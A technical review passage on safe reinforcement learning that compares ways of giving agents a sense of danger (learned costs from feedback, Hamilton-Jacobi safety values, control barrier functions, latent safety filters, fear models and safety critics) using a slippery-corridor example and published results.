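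The same theorem limits what potential-based shaping can do for safety. Suppose the waterside cells are slippery, and each attempt to leave one has a 10% chance of a fall that ends the episode without further points. The short route now ends in the water 27% of the time, but its average of 3.58 points still beats the long route's 2, and no potential can change that ranking. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one whose Q-values start from the potential. Shaping therefore acts as an initial estimate of each state's value, which can steer early exploration but is later corrected by experience.

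A penalty that changes the best policy can therefore be what the designer needs. In the slippery version, any penalty above 0.58 per waterside cell makes the agent take the long route. A penalty of 1 happens to suit both floors, because the short route is still best on the dry one. But 0.5 is too small for the slippery floor, and 2 is too large for the dry one. The designer has to know how slippery the floor is to choose a suitable penalty.

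Penalizing the fall itself avoids the problem on the dry floor, because an agent that never falls in never receives the penalty, however large it is. But the agent has to fall in before it learns anything from the penalty.

The violation penalty is not a potential difference, so it is not guaranteed in general to leave the best policy unchanged. Marchesini and colleagues say that penalties can preserve the best policy, but not in navigation, where safe policies have to go round obstacles. Yang and colleagues give a proof that their penalty doesn't affect the optimality of the policy. If that is right, a fully trained agent will follow a rule only where doing so is compatible with earning the most reward. The two may be compatible in their control tasks, but a designer often adds a safety rule because the reward favours something unsafe.

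### Dangers that are easier to recognise than to describe

A passenger can often tell that a driver is overtaking recklessly, but defining reckless overtaking in terms of speeds and distances is much harder. In such cases the designer can ask people to judge examples and train a model to infer the cost from their judgements.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, introduced a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator watches an episode, divided into segments, and marks each segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The label doesn't show which state was to blame. RLSF gives every state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the result. With enough data, the estimated probability that a state is safe is

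p(s, a) = (appearances in safe segments) / (all appearances)

and the state gets a cost of 1 if this is below one half.

Suppose each segment in the icy corridor is a whole episode. Of all the visits to cell 1, 75% belong to episodes that end in the water, so its estimated safety is 0.25 and RLSF marks it as unsafe, although the agent is still dry there. Chirra and colleagues treat this as an overestimate, which is correct if the cost is meant to mark only the water. But 0.75 is also the failure probability of cell 1 under the policy that produced the episodes. The classifier has learned how likely failure is, which an indicator cost omits, and RLSF discards most of this information when it rounds the result to 0 or 1. On the damp floor, the estimated safety of cell 1 is 0.753, so its cost is 0, the same as on the dry floor.

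RLSF can overestimate cost by marking safe states as unsafe, but it does not mark unsafe states as safe. A policy that meets the limit on the inferred cost therefore also meets it on the true cost. This guarantee requires accurate labels and enough feedback on every state. Shorter segments reduce the overestimate but require more labels.

In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the return of an agent that knew the true cost, though the comparison used that agent's best run. In four of the harder tasks, including one where a robot must reach goals among obstacles, the evaluator had to label every step. The evaluator was a script with access to the true cost, so the experiments don't show how well RLSF works with human evaluators who get tired or disagree.

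Comparisons can be easier to give than labels. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use a dataset that records which of two episodes an annotator preferred and whether each episode was safe. The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring episode 1 depends on how much lower its estimated cost Ĉ is:

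P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues argue that this model ranks episodes well but estimates the size of their costs unreliably, and a constraint depends on size. Suppose four drives have true costs of 2, 4, 6 and 100, and the limit on the average is 10. A model that estimates 2, 4, 6 and 12 ranks the drives correctly and puts only the last one above the limit, as it should. But its estimated average is 6 when the true average is 28, so the agent's driving wrongly appears to meet the limit. Large costs like this are common in safe reinforcement learning because one accident often leads to others.

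PbCRL adds a *dead zone*, which requires an unsafe episode's estimated cost to exceed the threshold by a margin δ. The ordinary model only requires the cost to cross the threshold. The dead zone therefore raises the estimates for unsafe episodes. During training, the algorithm also adjusts δ to bring the predicted share of unsafe episodes closer to the share in the labels.

They compared PbCRL with RLSF and with PPO-BT, their name for PPO combined with an ordinary Bradley–Terry cost model. They adapted PPO-BT from Safe RLHF, a method for training language models. The average return and true cost on three navigation tasks were as follows.

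| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

PPO-BT exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, which fits the argument about underestimated costs. PbCRL stayed within it and lost little return except on Push. The poor returns of RLSF are harder to interpret. Chirra and colleagues reported a return of 24.7 on their own version of the goal task, but they used labels for single steps and a limit of 40. Li and colleagues attribute the low return to overestimated costs from segment labels, so the difference may be due as much to the kind of feedback as to the algorithm. PbCRL assumes that feedback contains no noise or contradictions.

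### Costs from language and vision models

A designer can also ask a language model to write the cost function. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) includes a prompt for a Python function that returns 1 if an observation is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The prompt contains a description of the cost and the observations, and an instruction to be "a little more conservative" by also marking situations that are close to a violation. The resulting function is like a hand-written rule in most respects. An engineer can read and test it, but it can only cover hazards that the language model infers from the description and that show up in the observations.

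A designer can also use a vision-language model as a shortcut, though it is less transparent. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can compare each camera frame with a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and return a similarity score. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, claimed that such a score could detect danger before a collision. They used its average over each round of training to adjust the penalty weight in a constrained algorithm. At medium difficulty in the MetaDrive driving simulator, their full method reduced the share of catastrophic episodes, those with a cost more than four times the limit, from 41% to 26%. They found no such benefit at the easy or hard level.

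Their later results don't support the claim. In September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) reported in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that no CLIP score rose before collisions in a racing simulation and that the scores had a negligible effect on the penalty weight. Averaging over a whole round also discards the timing of any warning. The MetaDrive results had changed too. With CLIP, catastrophes fell from 31.6% to 19.4% at the hard level, but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% at the easy level and showed no clear change at medium. The improvement at the hard level may partly come from cars driving less, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% without it.

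*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026) examined what the scores measure. Tetteh and Fleming recorded races by policies that had no access to the scores and looked at the steps before 130 collisions. A confidence score based on the difference between "safe" and "danger" captions changed about 20 steps before contact, but the change was large when obstacles were far away and statistically indistinguishable from zero when they were near. Negating the "safe" captions made almost no difference, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect. The score most likely measured how much the picture looked like a racing car on a track, and a car that has gone off course looks less like one.

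This evidence comes from one team, mostly using a small version of CLIP. With a larger version, similarity to the danger captions did rise before contact, so better models may produce better scores. But a lower accident rate isn't enough to show that a score detects danger. In MetaDrive, replacing the confidence score with a constant still led to fewer catastrophes than training without CLIP, and the difference in results between the constant and the real score was too small to detect.

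### Hazards nobody listed

A fixed rule can account for chance if the designer works out the probabilities beforehand. A designer who knows that the corridor is damp can assign cell 1 a risk of 0.247, but the number will stay the same if the floor freezes. The rule also doesn't reflect how much the agent knows, so an untrained agent and an experienced one get the same risk. A state that no rule covers gets a risk of 0, the same as a state the designer has checked and found harmless.

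Hand-written properties missed some unsafe states even in the simple robot arenas. When Marchesini and colleagues used only these properties, fewer than one on average applied to each unsafe state. Generating a property after each failure fills the gap, but only after the robot has had the accident.

The new property may also describe the hazard poorly. Suppose one wall of the arena is glass, which the lasers pass through. The robot's readings show open space, so the rule about obstacles in front doesn't apply and the robot drives into the wall. The property generated from this collision forbids driving forward when the readings show open space and the goal is at roughly the same distance and direction as it was at the collision. It would discourage the robot from crossing floor that really is open, and do nothing when the robot approaches the same glass with the goal in a different direction.

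Costs learned from feedback have a similar weakness, because the evaluator can only judge episodes that have already happened. RLSF focuses feedback on unfamiliar states by keeping a rough count of the states in past feedback and showing the evaluator only episodes that contain enough new ones. This worked better with about 1,950 queries on average than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000. But the count only affects which episodes the evaluator sees. When an agent is about to enter a state for the first time, the classifier still gives it a cost of 0 or 1, with no indication that the cost is a guess.

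## What does distance to an unsafe state tell the agent?

Distance is different for a car five metres from a wall and a car fifty metres away, whereas an indicator cost is the same for both. An agent with a suitable sensor can measure distance at every step without having an accident first. But two states at the same distance can differ greatly in danger, because distance doesn't account for how fast the agent is moving or how reliably it can get away.

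### Metres, seconds and steps

*Spatial distance* is how far the agent is from the nearest unsafe state. To compute it, the designer only needs to know where both are. The Manhattan distance that helped the agent in the island experiment is an example. Spatial distance ignores anything between the two, so an agent behind a fence can be one metre from a canal even though it can't fall in.

*Distance in steps* is the fewest steps in which the agent could reach an unsafe state. It accounts for the fence, but computing it requires a map of which states lead to which.

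*Time to collision* is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. It requires the velocities of the agent and the obstacle, and an assumption about how they will move next, usually that both keep their speed and direction.

In the corridor, cells 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3 cells from the water, and as many steps, on every floor. But their failure probabilities depend on the floor, and cell 1 on the damp floor is about as dangerous as cell 3 on ice. Time to collision is even less useful here. An agent walking towards the goal isn't moving towards the water, so its time to collision is infinite until it slips.

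None of the three calculations uses the slip probability q. This may not matter if the agent always walks on the same floor, because the risk falls with every extra cell and a network can learn from experience how to convert distance to risk. If the floor changes between episodes and the agent can't see which one it is on, no single conversion is right for all of them. A steps-to-cost distribution, which gives a probability for each number of steps, could distinguish the floors.

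### Can the car still stop?

Suppose two cars are driving straight at a wall 20 m away, with no room to steer round it. Both can brake at 8 m/s². A car braking at b m/s² from a speed of v m/s needs v²/(2b) metres to stop.

| | Slow car | Fast car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Distance to wall | 20 m | 20 m |
| Time to collision at constant speed | 4 s | 1 s |
| Stopping distance | 1.6 m | 25 m |
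| Distance left after full braking | 18.4 m | −5 m |

The fast car hasn't touched anything yet, but it will hit the wall at about 9 m/s even if the driver brakes immediately. Spatial distance doesn't distinguish between the cars.

Time to collision ranks these two cars correctly, but it would rank others wrongly. A car 3 m from the wall at 5 m/s has 0.6 s left and can still stop. A car 50 m away at 30 m/s has 1.7 s left but needs 56 m to stop. Any warning threshold high enough to catch the faster car would also raise a false alarm for the slower one.

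The last row of the table is a *Hamilton-Jacobi safety value*, named after the type of differential equation that it solves in continuous time. The designer first chooses a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in unsafe states and positive elsewhere. Here it is the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. The safety value is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from now on if it does everything it can to keep that margin large:

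V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

For a car at distance x from the wall, driving towards it at speed v, this gives V = x − v²/16. From 20 m, the car can stop if its speed is at most 17.9 m/s. A state with a negative value is *doomed*, meaning that the agent will reach an unsafe state whatever it does. Some papers reverse the signs, so that positive values are dangerous.

The safety value is calculated for the best possible driver. If the driver of the slow car is asleep, the value is still 18.4 m, although the failure probability under the car's actual policy is 1. This makes the safety value a natural choice for an action filter, which can leave any policy in control until the next state would have a value near zero, then switch to the actions that maximise the value. The safety value also does not measure whether the agent makes progress towards a goal. Hsu, Rubies-Royo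 and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can typically stay safe by remaining at rest forever.

### Learning the safety value

A short formula is enough when only two numbers describe a car. Most systems have no such formula, so the traditional method divides the state space into a grid and calculates the value at every point. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of this method at six variables.

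Reinforcement learning can approximate the value from experience instead. The starting point is a recursion that relates the value of a state to the value of the next one, s′:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The smallest margin from now on is the lesser of the current margin and the smallest future margin. Many safe steps can make up for one crash in a sum of rewards, but they can't raise the minimum.

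This equation has too many solutions. For a parked car 20 m from the wall whose best action is to stay parked, it reduces to V = min{20, V}. The correct answer, 20, satisfies it, but so does every lower value. If a learner's first guess is too low, updating it with this equation would leave it unchanged.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a discount factor γ:

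V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The terms do the following:

- ℓ(s) is the present margin, which the agent observes or calculates at every step.
- The maximum over actions is the value of the next state if the agent chooses the safest action.
- The minimum keeps whichever of these two is smaller.
- The weights γ and 1 − γ mix that minimum with the present margin. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and only the present margin counts.

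The recursion is now a *contraction*, meaning that each update multiplies the largest difference between any two estimates by at most γ, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any first guess. With γ = 0.9, the parked car's value must satisfy V = 2 + 0.9 · min{20, V}, and the only solution is V = 20. A first guess of −100 becomes −88, then −77.2, and gradually approaches 20.

Q-learning can use the right-hand side as the target for its estimates. Each update needs only one recorded step and its margin, so the agent doesn't need a model of how the world works. But if the data contain no crash, every margin is positive and the recursion uses only positive numbers. Although the margin is more informative than an indicator cost, someone still has to supply examples of failure, usually from a simulator.

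Fisac and colleagues compared the results of Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives error rates for a smaller problem. A simulated car with a constant speed of 1 m/s and a minimum turning radius of 0.8 m must avoid a round obstacle of 0.5 m radius by steering. If the car is heading straight for the obstacle's centre, it must start turning about half a metre from the edge, but if it is driving directly away, it is safe right beside the obstacle.

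A deep Q-network trained with the discounted recursion and given the car's exact position and heading correctly classified 98% of states as safe or doomed. Doomed states made up 22% of the total, and the network classified about one in twenty of them as safe (1.1% of all states). Its steering policy avoided the obstacle from 246 of 250 starting states where an exact controller could guarantee safety.

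### What the discount changes

Discounting can make a state look safe even when failure is unavoidable. Suppose a conveyor belt carries the corridor agent one cell to the left at every step, whatever the agent does. Let the margin be the cell number minus 0.5, which is −0.5 in the water. Without discounting, every cell on the belt has a value of −0.5, because the agent is certain to end up in the water.

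| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| γ = 0.9 | −0.40 | −0.21 | 0.06 |

With γ = 0.9, the present margin of 2.5 outweighs a fall three steps away, so cell 3 wrongly gets a positive value. A higher γ corrects the error but makes learning converge more slowly. Setting the margin in the water to −5 would also correct it here. Without a discount, the classification depends only on where the margin is negative, but discounting makes it depend on the designer's choice of scale too.

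Hsu and colleagues extended the method to problems in which the agent also has to reach a target. In their version, discounting can make a good state look bad but not the reverse, because an episode that ends early counts as a success only if the agent has already reached the target. They note that the earlier safety-only version does not have this guarantee.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues for adding the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different recursion that keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in the right place, and its numerical results agree closely with exact solutions. The 2019 form is still used, for example in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning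 for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) and, for humanoid robots, in the background to *λ-Reachability* (2026). Both rely on the discounted value approaching the true one as γ approaches 1. But training requires a particular γ, and in the conveyor belt example 0.9 can be too low even for a danger three steps away.

### Preparing for the worst slip

So far, the only uncertainty has been about what the agent will do. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis usually handles chance by adding an opponent. The designer specifies a set of possible disturbances d, such as gusts of wind up to a certain strength, and the opponent picks the most harmful one at each step:

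V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of [ min over d of V(s′) ] }

The next state s′ now depends on both a and d. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a continuous version in which the opponent may respond to the agent's actions but can't anticipate its future ones. If the value is positive, the agent can stay safe against every disturbance in the set.

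A third car is 20 m from the wall at 15 m/s. On a dry road it stops in 14 m. If the road might be wet, with braking as weak as 4 m/s², the car needs 28 m in the worst case and its value is −8. The value would be the same whether the road is wet every other day or once in a century.

The corridor agent has the same problem. Suppose the disturbance is a slip, which can happen on the damp floor and on ice but not on the dry floor, and the agent has to keep moving. The opponent can make it slip at every step, so every cell on the damp floor is doomed, just as on ice.

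For models with random transitions, Nakamura and colleagues use the average over possible next states instead of the worst one. In the corridor, the average produces the opposite error. From cell 1 on ice, the agent is equally likely to land in the water (−0.5) or in cell 2 (1.5). The average is 0.5, so the cell counts as safe.

| Cell 1 | Failure probability | Worst-case value | Average-case value |
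|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damp | 0.247 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Icy | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither the worst case nor the average separates the damp floor from the icy one. The worst case depends on which slips are possible and ignores how often they happen. The average takes frequency into account, but because it averages margins, a large margin after a lucky step can cancel out a fall. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants more caution could take the worst of several sampled outcomes, or a risk measure such as conditional value-at-risk.

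Worst-case values also don't distinguish chance from ignorance. An experienced agent that is certain the floor is icy and a new one that can't rule it out would both include slips in the set of disturbances, so they would get the same value. More experience helps only if it lets the designer remove a disturbance from the set.

Ganai and colleagues warn that preparing for the worst case can make an agent excessively conservative, and they consider random disturbances a more reasonable setting for many applications. But only three of the 14 main works they classify include randomness in the dynamics, and one of those ignores it in the Hamilton-Jacobi part. Most of the methods that learn without a model assume deterministic dynamics.

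This caution may be justified for a small drone, since a single crash can end the experiment. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), a quadrotor learned to fly under a Hamilton-Jacobi filter without crashing, although the filter modelled it as a point mass. A worst-case guarantee covers only the disturbances the designer included, so the framework also checks new observations against its assumptions and intervenes earlier when they stop matching. When the researchers introduced a strong disturbance in flight, the quadrotor backed away from it.

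### Control barrier functions

A filter based on the safety value can wait until the last moment and then brake as hard as possible. A *control barrier function* intervenes more gradually. It is a function h(s) that is positive inside a set of safe states and zero at the edge, with a limit on how quickly it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive. Far inside the safe set, h is large and the rule allows it to fall quickly. At the edge, the rule doesn't allow h to fall at all, so an agent that obeys the rule can't leave the set.

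For the cars, h = x − v²/16 works. At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, h is 13.75. With α = 0.5 per second, the rule requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, while a filter based directly on the safety value wouldn't require any braking yet. As h approaches zero, the braking required by the rule rises to the full 8 m/s².

Distance alone would not work as a barrier function here. If h = x, the fast car already breaks the rule, and braking can't fix this immediately because the car takes time to slow down. A useful barrier function must therefore account for how the agent moves. The designer or a learning algorithm proposes a function and must then check that every state in the safe set has an action that satisfies the rule. The function may also exclude states from which the agent could have stayed safe.

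In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma jointly learn a barrier certificate, a dynamics model and a policy, aiming for no safety violations during training. Their algorithm requires no prior knowledge of the dynamics, but it needs a safe initial policy, even if that policy earns almost no reward.

### Distances between images

An agent that sees only camera images has no direct measurement of distance. Pixel differences between the current image and images of past dangers are a poor substitute, since a shadow can change more pixels than a missing guard rail. A neural network can instead turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, called the image's *features* or *latent representation*, and the agent can measure distances between those lists.

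*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) uses distance to unsafe states to correct an over-cautious action filter. The filter relies on Q-values learned in related environments and treats any action whose value is below the average for the current state as unsafe. Nearly every state has such an action, even in the middle of an empty room, so the filter keeps interfering where there is no danger.

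Doan and colleagues therefore check first whether the state itself is dangerous, and count it as unsafe if some action could lead from it into lava. An encoder network f turns each image into 50 numbers. Its *contrastive loss* for a pair of images o₁ and o₂, where D is the distance between f(o₁) and f(o₂), is

- D² if both states are safe or both are unsafe
- max(0, 10 − D²) if one is safe and the other isn't

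Training therefore pulls states of the same kind together and pushes safe and unsafe states at least √10, or about 3.2, apart. A second loss penalizes a decoder's errors in reconstructing the image from the features. During exploration, the agent keeps a buffer of features from up to 100 unsafe states it has visited. At each step, it draws ten of them and averages their distances from the current state. If the average is below 2.5, the action filter runs and replaces unsafe actions with probability 0.95. Otherwise, the agent acts without the filter.

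The method was tested on three versions of a grid world in which the agent has to cross rivers of lava to reach a goal. With the original filter alone, the agent stayed near its starting point and earned no reward. With the extra check, it reached the goal and earned the highest return of all five agents on two of the three maps. It entered lava far less often than agents without a filter, but more often than the agent with only the original filter. The exact ranking is uncertain because each method was run only three times and variance was high on two of the maps.

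The word "distance" is slightly misleading here, because the loss trains the encoder to separate two classes. A cell two steps from the lava and a cell eight steps away are both safe, so the loss pulls their encodings towards the same point. In the corridor, a step left from cell 1 leads into the water even when the floor is dry, so cell 1 would be unsafe and cells 2 and 3 would be safe on all three floors. The agent learns to recognise unsafe states in images, but not to distinguish finer degrees of danger.

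Using the average distance can also make the agent treat an unsafe state as safe. Suppose the stored unsafe states form two equal clusters 6 apart, one for lava ahead and one for lava to the left. A state identical to those in the first cluster has a distance of 0 from half the buffer and 6 from the other half. Its average is 3, which is above the threshold, so the agent would treat it as safe. The contrastive loss discourages such clusters on the training map, but they could still form on a new map. Using the distance to the nearest stored state would avoid this problem, but a single wrong entry in the buffer would then have more influence.

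### Safety values in an imagined world

Nakamura and colleagues calculate a Hamilton-Jacobi value in a learned feature space, rather than measuring how similar the current image is to a past failure. Their method, the *Latent Safety Filter*, is for failures that people recognise easily but can't describe as a distance, such as sweets spilling from a bag.

It works in four steps:

1. A *world model* learns from recorded images and actions. It has an encoder that turns images into features, and a predictor that estimates the next features for a given action.
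2. People or a simulator label images in which a failure is visible. A classifier learns to give their features a negative number and all others a positive one. This number serves as the margin ℓ.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm applies the discounted recursion to sequences that the world model imagines, so learning the value requires no further accidents.
4. At run time, the filter predicts the features that would follow the proposed action. If their value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

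To see how much accuracy this loses, they repeated the steering test with images and the car's heading instead of its exact state. The filter was almost as accurate as before, classifying 97.6% of states correctly. It missed fewer doomed states (about 1 in 70 instead of 1 in 20) but labelled more safe states as doomed. Its policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states.

A second simulation shows more clearly the difference between a visible failure and a state from which failure can no longer be avoided. A robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it may touch and tilt but must not knock over. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier reacted at step 28, when they lay flat.

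The same task policy ran 50 times with each of several filters. SQRL blocks actions when a safety critic's risk estimate exceeds a threshold.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The Latent Safety Filter had the best results in every column, but it avoided toppling in only four more runs out of 50 than SQRL with a threshold of 0.1, which could be chance. The stronger result is that a slightly stricter threshold made SQRL almost useless for the task. The Latent Safety Filter's threshold was also chosen by hand, at 0.4 where theory suggests 0, and results for other values aren't reported.

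A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter rarely interfered with it.

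However, every new kind of failure requires a new safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) trains one filter for many constraints by treating any training image as something the robot might have to avoid. A user can then show the robot a picture of the forbidden situation, and the filter treats every state with similar enough features as a failure. *CrossSafe* (2026) works towards filters that carry over from one robot body to another.

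### When similar features hide different dangers

Learned features can track danger only if the observations contain the information that the danger depends on. For example, a photograph taken from a car 20 m from a wall looks the same whether the car is moving at 5 m/s or 20 m/s, so a risk function that uses only the photograph must assign the same risk at both speeds, however well it has been trained. For the Skittles task, the world model receives the last three frames along with the robot's position readings and actions, so it can detect motion, but these inputs don't show where the sweets are inside the bag.

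Features that capture how things look may miss how they behave, even when the necessary information is present. Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on bags that were not in its training data. It prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights, though it began to intervene too late for the classic ones. They suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar objects, while the predictor had no information that they would move differently. Dry and icy floors that look alike would cause the same mistake.

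Gaps in the training data can make the filter classify safe states as unsafe or unsafe states as safe. When the recordings for the steering test contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Training data that lack examples of a failure are more dangerous. If the data contain no spills, the world model can't predict one, and the recursion will calculate a high safety value from the harmless future that the model predicts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this case.

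Distance to stored failures has a similar weakness. An image unlike anything in training may be far from every stored failure simply because it is unfamiliar, and the check by Doan and colleagues would then let the agent act freely. The image would also be far from familiar states, which would be a reason for caution.

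## What does a learned probability of failure tell the agent?

Cell 1 is equally close to the water on a dry, damp or icy floor, so distance alone can't be used to distinguish the floors. They differ in how often past attempts ended in the water. An agent can estimate this failure probability from experience, without a map or a designer's rule, as long as something marks each accident when it happens. But the estimate applies to the behaviour that produced the experience, and it can't be much more accurate than the record of accidents it is based on.

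### Learning from the steps before an accident

One approach treats the problem as classification. Lipton and colleagues did this with *intrinsic fear*, an early method that dates from 2016. The designer chooses a number of steps k, called the *fear radius*, and the method then works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent puts the last k states in a permanent store of danger states and the earlier ones in a store of safe states.
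2. A separate network, the fear model F, trains on equal numbers of states from both stores. It learns to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
3. The agent subtracts this output from its ordinary learning target:

y = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty, and the algorithm raises λ gradually from 0. Because the danger store is permanent, the fear model can still predict catastrophes that the agent has learned to avoid.

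The fear radius is a safety horizon. On the damp floor, the chance of a fall within one step is 0.2 in cell 1 and 0 in cell 2. Within three steps, it is 0.232 in cell 1, 0.04 in cell 2 and 0.008 in cell 3. If the radius is too short, the warning comes too late. On Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues noticed that in bad runs the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5. They settled on a radius of 20.

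With intrinsic fear, agents in Adventure Seeker stopped dying within 14 runs. Results on three Atari games were more mixed. In Asteroids the agent scored higher and lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest it scored higher while losing lives about as often as it did without fear. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, an ordinary DQN never scored within the time limit, while the agent with fear learned to play. Part of that improvement may come from more frequent feedback of any kind.

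Lipton and colleagues also proved that the penalty from a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. They used λ = 40 in Adventure Seeker, so the bound is less than 1, the largest possible loss, only if ε is below 2.5%. That condition is hard to meet in this game because the reward is highest next to the edge.

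The fear model's output is not a true probability, because half of its training examples are danger states however rare danger is. If only 1% of all stored states are danger states, a state that leads to catastrophe 1% of the time gets an output of 0.5. Such an output may be acceptable in a penalty, whose weight the designer has to tune anyway, but would be misleading in a constraint that allows failure in 1% of episodes.

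Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent fear without any accidents during task training. The agent walks along a simulated pavement towards a goal, and the episode ends without penalty if it steps into the road. Before task training, a network with an external memory learned from 38 short sequences of approaching the road and 38 of other movements. During task training, the agent received a penalty whenever the similarity between its last few views and the dangerous sequences passed a threshold.

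| Agent | Average steps per episode (limit 150) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear penalty | 115 | 0 |
| Fear learned from single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear learned from sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear learned from sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear learned from sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

With the fear penalty, the agent survived longer at two of the three thresholds but almost never reached the goal. For comparison, Sanchez and colleagues cite an average reward of 0.769 for a method that starts from a known good policy. The version of the penalty learned from single images did worse than no penalty. It penalised the agent at every step, so the agent did best by ending the episode as quickly as possible, which meant walking into the road.

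### Safety critics

A fear radius forces the designer to decide in advance how far ahead danger matters. A *safety critic* avoids this with a recursion, like the one that ordinary reinforcement learning uses for value. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, used one in SQRL, the method that Nakamura and colleagues later compared with their Latent Safety Filter. The critic estimates the failure probability of taking action a in state s:

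Q(s, a) = 1 if s is unsafe

Q(s, a) = γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ] otherwise

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy chooses there. Without discounting (γ = 1), the recursion gives the true failure probability. In cell 1 of the damp corridor, a step to the right has a 20% chance of ending in the water and an 80% chance of ending in cell 2, where the risk is 0.059. The risk of the step is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.059 = 0.247.

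With γ = 0.9, a failure after t steps counts only 0.9ᵗ.

| Damp floor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.247 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.211 | 0.044 | 0.008 |

Discounting makes learning easier because a failure has less effect on the critic's estimates for states long before it, but it also makes every estimate too low. A risk limit of 0.05 would rule out cell 2 under the true probabilities but allow it under the discounted estimates. A failure that is certain to happen in 50 steps would have an estimated risk of only 0.005.

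SQRL uses the critic as an action filter. The policy proposes several actions, the filter discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and the agent chooses among the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

A filter set at 0.1 allows the agent in cell 2 of the damp corridor to try to move right, at a risk of 0.059, but not to step left into cell 1, where the risk is 0.247. The filter can't prevent slips, however, and one in five attempts to move right from cell 2 ends in cell 1. No action in cell 1 passes the filter, so the agent takes the best available action there, which is to try to move right.

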